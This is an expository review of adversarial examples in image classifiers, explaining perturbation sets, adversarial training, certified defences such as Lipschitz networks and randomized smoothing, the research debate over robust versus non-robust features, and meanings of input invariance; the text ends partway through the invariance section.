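# Input invariances, robust features and certified defences against adversarial examples

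## What does it mean to prove that a classifier resists adversarial inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Researchers reported in 2013 and 2014 that neural networks are easy to fool this way, and have since written many papers on how to make them harder to fool. Some are about robust features, which are signals in the input that still predict the right label after an attack. Others are about invariances, which can mean either properties of the input that the attacker cannot change or transformations, such as a slight rotation, that should not change the answer. Others are about certified defences, which prove that no alteration of a stated kind to a given input will change the classifier's output.

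### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. If it is a neural network, it computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Its developers train the network by collecting inputs with known labels, picking a loss (a number that is large when the scores favour the wrong label) and adjusting the network's parameters until the average loss is low. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) point out in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* that this procedure takes the data as given and doesn't allow for inputs that someone has tampered with.

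The best-known illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the image network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in whichever direction would increase the network's loss. The picture looked the same, but the network now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

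Their explanation was that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average absolute value m. An attacker can change the score by εmn by raising each value with a positive weight by ε and lowering each value with a negative weight by ε. This effect grows with n even though each value still shifts by only ε. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

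Any claim of resistance depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this explicit by defining, for each input x, a perturbation set S(x) of all the altered versions of x that the attacker may produce. The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains every input within a fixed distance of the original. The distance is the largest change to any single pixel value under the ℓ∞ norm, and the square root of the sum of the squared changes (Euclidean distance) under the ℓ2 norm.

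The same attack can look small in one norm and large in the other. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to turn one value from black to white, or to shift a hundred values by 25 grey levels out of 255. The panda attack shifts values by a single grey level, the smallest possible change in ℓ∞, but doing so to each of 150,000 values gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5.

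A norm ball only roughly approximates the set of inputs that look the same to a person. Anderson and colleagues show a stickered stop sign that a driver can still read easily but that deep networks have misread. The stickers change some pixels a great deal, so the altered sign lies outside any small norm ball. Mądry and colleagues themselves listed richer notions of similarity as future work.

### Training against attacks

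Once there is a perturbation set, one can train for the worst case inside it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

min over θ of the average, over labelled inputs (x, y), of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed version of x on which the network does worst. The outer minimum is the developer's problem. Adversarial training alternates between them. In its standard form the developer starts somewhere in the norm ball around a training image, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. This procedure is projected gradient descent. The developer then updates the parameters on the altered image it has produced.

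It works rather well. Mądry and colleagues' networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best figure on CIFAR-10 is now 74%, achieved with 300 million artificially generated training images.

None of these numbers proves robustness, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require solving the inner maximum exactly, but an attack only finds some bad point in the perturbation set, and there may be a worse one. Mądry and colleagues did have evidence that the gap is small. They restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of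 several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conceded, however, that there could be isolated, much worse points that gradient-based search does not find.

Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded against distilled networks 100% of the time, which showed that the defence had stopped particular attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

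### Certificates

A certificate is a proof, for a given input, that the classifier's prediction is the same everywhere in a stated perturbation set. If the set is a norm ball, its radius is called the certified radius. Because the proof covers every point in the set, it holds against any attack that stays within the set, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. It does not show that the prediction matches the true label.

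Researchers score a whole classifier by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that have a certificate of the stated size. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy because an input without a certificate may still be safe.

Exact methods can in principle settle every case by determining whether any perturbation of an input within a given radius changes a network's prediction. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, this problem is NP-complete, so computation time can grow very rapidly with network size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that nobody had scaled exact methods beyond networks of about 100,000 units. Practical certificates are therefore conservative. Some come from relaxations, which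 replace the network with a simpler outer approximation and check that instead. For ℓ2 norm balls, however, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) identifies Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading approaches.

### Lipschitz bounds

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. L limits how steep the function can be.

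Let F(x) be the network's list of scores, with label A on top and label B the runner-up, and let the attacker add a perturbation δ of ℓ2 length ‖δ‖. The list of scores then moves by at most L‖δ‖. The most damaging way to spend that movement is to push A down and B up by equal amounts, L‖δ‖/√2 each, which narrows the gap between them by √2 · L‖δ‖. As long as this is less than the original gap, A stays on top. The certified radius is therefore

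R = (F_A(x) − F_B(x)) / (√2 · L)

a result that Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved and then built a training method around. A network with L = 1 and a gap of 0.34 gets a radius of 0.24. The calculation takes one run of the network and involves no chance.

A large gap does not guarantee robustness unless L is also small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but an attacker could erase it by moving the image a distance of about 0.07, so by the formula its L must be above 100. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on that image, more than three times the distance at which the ordinary one failed.

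L is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the network's layers always gives a valid upper bound, but usually a loose one, because the bound is reached only if every layer stretches its input in the worst direction at once. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the computed bound for a network with ordinary training was about 40 times too large, which makes the certified radius 40 times too small. The remedy is to build the network so that the bound is tight. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, and no other operation stretches them either, then L = 1 by construction.

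The developer then has to train for large gaps as well. Tsuzuku and colleagues added √2 · cL to every wrong label's score during training, so that the right label's score has to exceed the others by enough to certify a chosen radius c. This fails if c is too large, because the best available solution is then a network that gives the same answer for every input.

For years, most of these networks had 32 million parameters or fewer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training with less computation, and scaled up to between one and two billion parameters. *LipNeXt* improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models on ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. It does not use attention, the central operation in the transformer networks used for language models, because attention in its usual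 form has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The theorem is about real numbers, and the program that applies it may not compute them accurately. A common routine for measuring how much a matrix stretches vectors approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate of L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which a formal check of a published certifier exposed errors of this general sort. A model had certificates for 98.42% of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, but adversarial examples were found within that radius.

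### Randomized smoothing

The other approach leaves the network unchanged and builds a new classifier from it. Any classifier f can serve as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds independent random noise to each of many copies of the input x, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. A small perturbation of x shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The shifted distribution mostly overlaps the original, so each label's share of the vote cannot change much.

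Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how far. The smoothed classifier's prediction is constant within an ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each pixel value, pA is the probability that f returns the leading label A on a noisy copy of x, and pB is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The formula remains valid with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB.

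If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker could shift a hundred pixel values by 16 grey levels each without changing the prediction.

The proof considers all base classifiers that return A on 90% of the noisy copies of x and finds the one whose vote for A falls most when an attacker shifts x by δ. This worst-case classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, and its vote for A drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the worked case, a shift of 0.3 lowers the vote from 90% to 75% at worst, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where A stops winning. Because this classifier fits the observed vote shares, nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 radius without knowing more about f than those shares.

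The randomised smoothing guarantee is also a Lipschitz argument. Brau and colleagues show that Φ⁻¹ of a label's smoothed vote share has a slope of at most 1/σ. This bound comes from the noise, so it holds however large or steep the base network is. The gap between two labels on the Φ⁻¹ scale therefore closes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives Cohen and colleagues' formula for the certified radius.

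The drawback is that nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading label, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on pA, with a chance of error, α, of at most 0.001. It takes pB to be 1 − pA and returns no certificate if the bound on pA is below one half. On 2019 hardware, this took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 55 for radii fixed in advance, mostly by stopping early on easy cases.

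Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, the true pA could be slightly below 1, and the strongest lower bound the data support is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. So no input can get a certified radius above about 3.8σ, even if the base classifier returns the same label for every image. Increasing n to a million would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

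Larger radii therefore require a larger σ, but the added noise destroys image content along with the perturbation. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show this trade-off.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy | Ceiling on the radius (3.8σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 | 3.8 |

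These radii are small compared with the attack that started the discussion. Changing every pixel value of a 224 × 224 photograph by one grey level produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.5. At that radius, Horváth and colleagues certified 26% of ImageNet test images with a single network trained on noisy images, and 34% with three networks and a better training method.

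## What are robust features, and does the evidence for them hold?

Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing limit how far a small change can move a classifier's output, but they don't explain why ordinary networks react so strongly to small changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the most influential explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label well, and that an attacker can reverse these patterns with a tiny change. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a network for using these patterns.

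### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues work with two labels, +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. How furry an animal looks could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixel values that means nothing to a person. The researchers shift and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, so that multiplying a feature by ten doesn't make it look more useful.

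A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over labelled inputs (x, y) from the data distribution. In words, f tends to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when the label is −1. If the two labels are equally common, the left-hand side is simply the correlation between the feature and the label, so it cannot exceed 1.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

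E[ min over x′ in S(x) of y · f(x′) ] ≥ γ

where S(x) is the perturbation set. Here the attacker looks at each input and its label, and pushes the feature as far towards the wrong label as S(x) permits. If the feature still agrees with the label on average after that, it is robust. Because γ is an average, it promises nothing about any single input.

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. It indicates the correct label on average on clean data, but an attacker can perturb the inputs so that on average it indicates the wrong one.

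The definitions are easiest to see at work on linear features, for which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula. Let f(x) = a·x / s, where a is a list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data (with the inputs centred on zero). If the attacker can move x by an ℓ2 distance of ε, then

usefulness under attack = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖/s

Two features can be equally useful on clean data but differ in robustness. Suppose both have weights of length 1 and a usefulness of 0.5, but the data have a standard deviation of 5 along the first and 0.2 along the second. An attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the first feature's usefulness by 0.1, to 0.4, and the second's by 2.5, to −2. For an ℓ∞ attack, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖a‖, which again gives the εmn of Goodfellow and colleagues.

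A feature is robust or non-robust only relative to an attacker. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for data that form two bell-shaped clouds, one per label. The classifier is vulnerable there because the attacker's ℓ2 distance differs from the distance the classifier uses, which counts a move as large if the data seldom vary that much in that direction. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data spread equally in all directions. Adversarial training blends the two distances, so the classifier relies less on directions with little spread, even where they help on clean data.

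A classifier in this framework returns the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Ordinary training chooses the weights to lower the loss on clean data, where only ρ matters.

### Training on robust features alone

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and treated the numbers in its last hidden layer, from which it computes the class scores, as the features. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent until the last hidden layer gave nearly the same numbers for it as for x. They saved the adjusted image with the label of x.

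Because the starting image is chosen at random, it is unrelated to the label. Any pattern that the robust network ignores should keep roughly the value it had in that image, so only patterns that the network uses should predict the label in the new training set. This assumes that the adjustment leaves the ignored patterns alone, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

They trained a new network on this "robustified" set without adversarial attacks and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network in place of the robust one.

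| How the CIFAR-10 network was trained | Accuracy with no attack | Under attack, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

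The same training procedure gave almost no robustness on the original images and a fair amount on the robustified ones, so ordinary networks are fragile at least partly because of the data. The result also held when the fresh network's architecture differed from that of the network used to make the images, so the images probably do not merely encode the first network's parameters. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps did not reduce accuracy at radius 0.25 much below 48%. The adversarially trained network is still far more robust, though, and other researchers later disputed what that gap means.

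### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

In the second, more surprising construction, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then chose a target label t for each training image, which was wrong in most cases. They altered each image, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, so that the network would output t, and saved the altered image with the label t. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs, mostly with the wrong labels. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

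They made two versions, one with random target labels and one in which the target is always the next label in the list, so that every bird is labelled "cat" and every deer "dog".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine broad animal classes from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next label in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

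Guessing would score about 10%. The fixed-label version is the stronger test because the visible content of its pictures is misleading. A network that learned from shapes would learn to label birds "cat" and would get clean birds wrong. The new network can classify clean birds correctly only if it has learned the faint pattern that the attack added to pictures labelled "bird", and if that pattern also occurs in real photographs of birds. If the attack had only exploited an accident of the first network, nothing learned from it would carry over to clean images.

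The random-label version has a loophole, because robust features can leak into it. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a single robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label. The attack then shifts the feature by 0.1 towards each picture's new label. This restores a weak correlation that a network can learn.

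In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh measured how much this leakage could matter by training a linear classifier on only ten provably robust linear features. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-label set. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since a non-linear classifier might extract more. Results from random labels therefore overstate what non-robust features can do alone, but this problem does not undermine the 43.7% result from the fixed-label set.

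Another commentator, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that it cannot be copying parameters, because the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures. They added that if it is copying features, those features must be good, or the new network would do badly on clean images.

### What the definition lets in

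Ilyas and colleagues themselves noted that their definition also admits combinations that nobody would intuitively call non-robust features. Goh's formula shows how. The robust feature from the earlier example has a usefulness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. If it is mixed in equal parts with a feature that has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is unrelated to both the label and the first feature, the rescaled mixture has a usefulness of about 0.35, and an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers that by about 1.8. The mixture therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature and the added feature only makes it fragile.

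They reply that the experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would change only the useless part, so the robust part would always be paired with the wrong label in the fixed-label set. A network trained on that set would then fail on clean images. Both they and Goh regarded finding a definition that separates the two cases as an open problem.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition vacuous. He pointed out that every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense, and that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. A feature's usefulness depends only on its values at inputs that actually occur, whereas its robustness also depends on its values at altered inputs, which the data do not constrain. Giving any robust feature the wrong sign at altered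 inputs that never occur naturally therefore removes all its robustness without changing its usefulness.

This objection seems right about the definition. It means that the existence of useful non-robust features, in the formal sense, is not a discovery about photographs. But the fixed-label experiment shows that networks trained in the ordinary way do learn such features, and that a second network can learn them from the first network's adversarial examples.

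### Attacks that exploit no predictive pattern

Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples need not involve predictive patterns. He trained a target network on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points. He then searched for perturbations that make the target network output a chosen wrong label while the other ten still output the correct one. If a pattern predicts the label, the other networks have probably learned it too and would react to it, so the search tends to avoid such patterns.

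With ℓ2 attacks, the search fooled the target network 99.3% of the time, but the same images made a newly trained network predict the chosen wrong label only 1.7% of the time. Images from ordinary attacks did so 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of perturbation.

| Perturbations in the training set | Clean test images that get their true label | Clean test images that get the next label in the list |
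|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary attack, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The networks trained on his perturbed images learned to label birds as "cats", as a person would from the visible content. They learned nothing about real images from the perturbations, and he called such adversarial examples bugs.

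He also gave a toy example in which the images are all white or all black, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can tell white from black even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A network trained on 10,000 such images was robust after one pass through the data. But once it had trained until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, a shift of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The data had no non-robust features for the network to learn, and the fragility came from bending the decision boundary around the wrong labels.

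Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs would not remove the problem. They also said that networks trained on their own fixed-label set follow the faint patterns more than the visible content. Nakkiran's runs with ordinary attacks showed the same for ℓ2, but for ℓ∞ the networks followed the visible content more, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The preference for non-robust features evidently depends on the attack.

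In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure how common bugs are among the adversarial examples that ordinary attacks find. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and compare the copies' average output on the original image and on the altered one. They divide the difference by the typical difference between clean images with the two labels. A score near 1 means that the alteration changes the copies' output about as much as switching to a clean image with the other label would. If the score is near 0, the alteration fools the attacked network but barely changes the copies' output.

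When successful ℓ∞ attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network changed each pixel value by at most one grey level, 64% of the altered images scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at three grey levels, 15% at five and 0.2% at eight. So the smallest perturbations mostly exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly change patterns that all the copies have learned. Bugs are also brittle. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour shifts used in training, 86% of the images made with Nakkiran's method went back to their original label, while 95% of images from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label.

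The measure counts anything the copies have in common as a feature of the data, so it would misclassify a blind spot that all networks of one design share. Still, it allowed a direct test of the 2019 reply. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they shift a little, cut the share of bugs at one grey level from 64% to 28%. But the smallest perturbation that could change the shared features stayed at an average of 0.013 per pixel value, the same as in the ordinary network, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Training can therefore remove many of the bugs and leave the non-robust features as fragile as before, much as Engstrom and colleagues had said.

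### Whether other training methods find the same features

All of these experiments trained networks to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn in other ways. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using the first of the 2019 constructions, then trained networks on them by four methods. One was ordinary training on labels, and the other three use no labels: contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, in which it fills in missing patches; and diffusion, in which it learns to remove noise. For each method, they then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal representation and measured its accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves on the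 original images.

They report the worst of the four fractions, which was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same, but well between different architectures trained on labels. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method and "not real features".

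Li and colleagues' numbers are informative, but their conclusion depends on changing the definition of a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and that correlation remains even if the feature doesn't help a network fill in missing patches. Li and colleagues require a feature to help under every training method. This requirement is defensible, since people presumably rely on features that are useful in this broader sense. But the non-robust features in their test came from a network trained on labels, and there is little reason to expect a method that never sees labels to pick out the faint patterns that happen to predict them.

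Li and colleagues' other finding weakens the evidence for robust features more. They attacked networks trained on the robustified images with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of four grey levels. A network trained with labels kept about 12% accuracy, and networks trained by the other methods kept almost none. Li and colleagues took this to mean that robust features alone do not make a network robust, and that part of the vulnerability comes from the model.

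Crawford and colleagues found the same gap but explained it differently. Their network trained on robustified CIFAR-10 had 42% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of three grey levels and 2% at eight, compared with 83% and 62% for an adversarially trained network. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at eight grey levels scored below 0.1 on their measure, whereas most would have scored near zero if bugs were responsible, so the attacks were changing shared features. Crawford and colleagues then repeated the 2019 construction with the network trained on robustified images as the guide. The new pictures looked like their random starting images, as they do when the guide is an ordinary network, so the supposedly robust training set had produced a network that uses non-robust features.

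Their explanation is that robust features can be made up of many non-robust ones, so an image built to contain robust features will also contain non-robust ones, which ordinary training can then learn. If so, the robustified dataset never isolated robust features. The weak robustness of models trained on it would then be evidence against the claim, central to the 2019 paper's first experiment, that non-robust features can be filtered out of a dataset, rather than evidence against robust features themselves.

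### Medical images

CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and show everyday objects. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical tasks, with images from sources such as CT, X-ray, ultrasound and tissue slides. A network trained only on altered images with random labels reached 59% on clean tissue slides, where guessing scores 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing scores 50%. (All accuracies here give each class equal weight.)

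They also compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on clean test images and on images with artificial damage, such as blur, noise, changed contrast and compression.

| Task and test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, damaged | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7% | 60.9% |

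So the phenomenon also occurs outside everyday photographs. A hospital whose images always come from the same well-kept scanner would lose accuracy by giving up non-robust features, while one with variable images would probably gain. But Mouton and colleagues used only random labels, so some of the 59% and 82% may come from the leakage that Goh measured. The table also does not isolate the effect of non-robust features, because adversarial training changes more about a network than which features it uses. The images were also no larger than those of CIFAR-10.

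### Features packed too closely together

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival explanation. It uses "feature" for a direction in a layer's activations, the list of numbers that the layer outputs. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition.

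The drawback is that features interfere with each other. An active feature also slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with its own, in proportion to the overlap. On normal inputs, few features are active at once, so the spurious activations are small and the network can learn an offset that suppresses them. An attacker can instead slightly activate many features that all interfere with the same target. The small effects add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels, and this can happen again at every layer.

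Gorton and Lewis tested this on a toy network trained to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making the features rarer in the training data, and vulnerability to attack rose with it, except for a dip at the point where features pair up in opposite directions. When they trained the networks to resist attacks, superposition fell.

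Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real image network, so they could test only the second direction, the effect of adversarial training on superposition, and only through a proxy. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features, on versions of ResNet18 with different degrees of adversarial training. Reconstruction was more accurate for more robust networks, as one would expect if they pack fewer features together. Attacks also increased the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351.

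Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that their experiments cannot show how much it contributes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes more cautiously, from toy models and vision transformers, that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary.

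The fixed-label experiment is a good test of the superposition account, because a new network has to learn something about clean images from the old network's interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations trigger combinations of useful features. For that to help a new network, its features would have to overlap in much the same way as the old one's. There is some support for this in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, where correlations and rarity in the data determine which features overlap. Networks trained on the same data might then share the same weaknesses. On this reading, superposition describes how a network represents patterns in the data in a way that small changes can disturb, and it competes with the 2019 account less than the papers' titles suggest.

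Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts. He gave the same toy network 30 high-amplitude features, which he called robust, and 70 low-amplitude features, which he called non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 low-amplitude features at all four levels of rarity he tried. At two of those levels, ordinary networks kept all 100 features. He argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack.

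That may well be true of real networks, but the experiment's design made the result almost inevitable. The high-amplitude features are 30 times as strong as the others and account for most of the input's length, and Elimadi set the attack at 10% of the average input length. At the highest level of rarity, the attack has a length of roughly 1, while no low-amplitude feature ever exceeds 0.2. The attack can therefore overwhelm any of the 70 low-amplitude features, so the network gains little by representing them. Elimadi also chose the levels of rarity from the range in which the effect appears, and notes that a network that reconstructs its input, with no labels to predict, only approximates the setting of the original definitions.

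### Features of the data or of the model

One central result has held up in experiments by three groups. Networks trained on altered images with consistently wrong labels classified clean CIFAR-10 images far more accurately than the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 43.7% for Ilyas and colleagues, 33.2% and 23.7% for Nakkiran with ordinary attacks, and 33.4% for Crawford and colleagues. Ordinary attacks on ordinary image classifiers therefore change patterns that help to predict the labels of unaltered images.

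It is much less clear that these patterns belong to the data alone. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that they do when they trained five architectures on a fixed-label set made with a separate standard ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as expected if different networks use the same patterns. But Li and colleagues found that networks share far fewer patterns when the training method changes. Engstrom and colleagues had allowed for something like this in 2019, when they wrote that a dataset may contain non-robust features that only certain architectures can learn.

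Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the 50,000 clean validation images of ImageNet. The ordinary network alone classified 5,002 of them correctly, and the robust network alone 2,140. They attribute the ordinary network's errors on those 2,140 images to non-robust features that pointed it to the wrong label. When they filtered out fine detail, it classified 32% of them correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had selected images that the ordinary network got wrong, so any change to the images could only raise its accuracy or leave it at zero.

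In a second, more telling experiment, they transplanted the fine detail of these images onto other pictures, and the network gave the new picture the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The detail misleads the network only in combination with the rest of the picture it came from. It also misleads different networks on different pictures. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other architectures, typically less than 15% of the images that misled at least one of two networks misled both. Within one architecture, changing only the strength of adversarial training reduced this share to between 40% and 47%.

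The data determine which functions of an input correlate with the label. A network's architecture and training affect which of these functions it uses and how they behave on altered inputs. A statement about a dataset's robust features is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a perturbation set and the kind of network learning them.

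## How does an input invariance relate to a robust feature?

A perturbation set can be defined by what the attacker cannot change instead of by a norm ball. For instance, a vandal who puts stickers on a stop sign doesn't change its octagonal shape. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, call such a property an invariance and argue that classifiers can use it to become more robust without losing accuracy. Shape therefore sounds like a robust feature too. The two ideas are related but easy to confuse, partly because researchers use "invariance" for three different things.

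### Three meanings of "invariance"

Chandrasekaran and colleagues write an invariance as a relation, a set of input pairs (x, x′). For example, the shape invariance contains every pair with shape(x) = shape(x′). The same notation works for all three meanings.

| Meaning | Condition on the pair (x, x′) | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Task invariance | x and x′ have the same true label | What the labels mean |
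| Model invariance | The classifier returns the same label for x and x′ | The classifier's design and training |
| Preserved attribute | a(x) = a(x′) for some attribute a, whenever the attacker can turn x into x′ | Limits on the attacker |

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an oracle, in practice a group of people, gives every input its true label or declares it unlabelable. A slight rotation of a photograph is a task invariance if the oracle's answer stays the same, and a model invariance if the classifier's answer does. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) defines a classifier as invariant to a group of transformations, such as all rotations, if its output is constant on each orbit, the set of all inputs that the group can make from one input.

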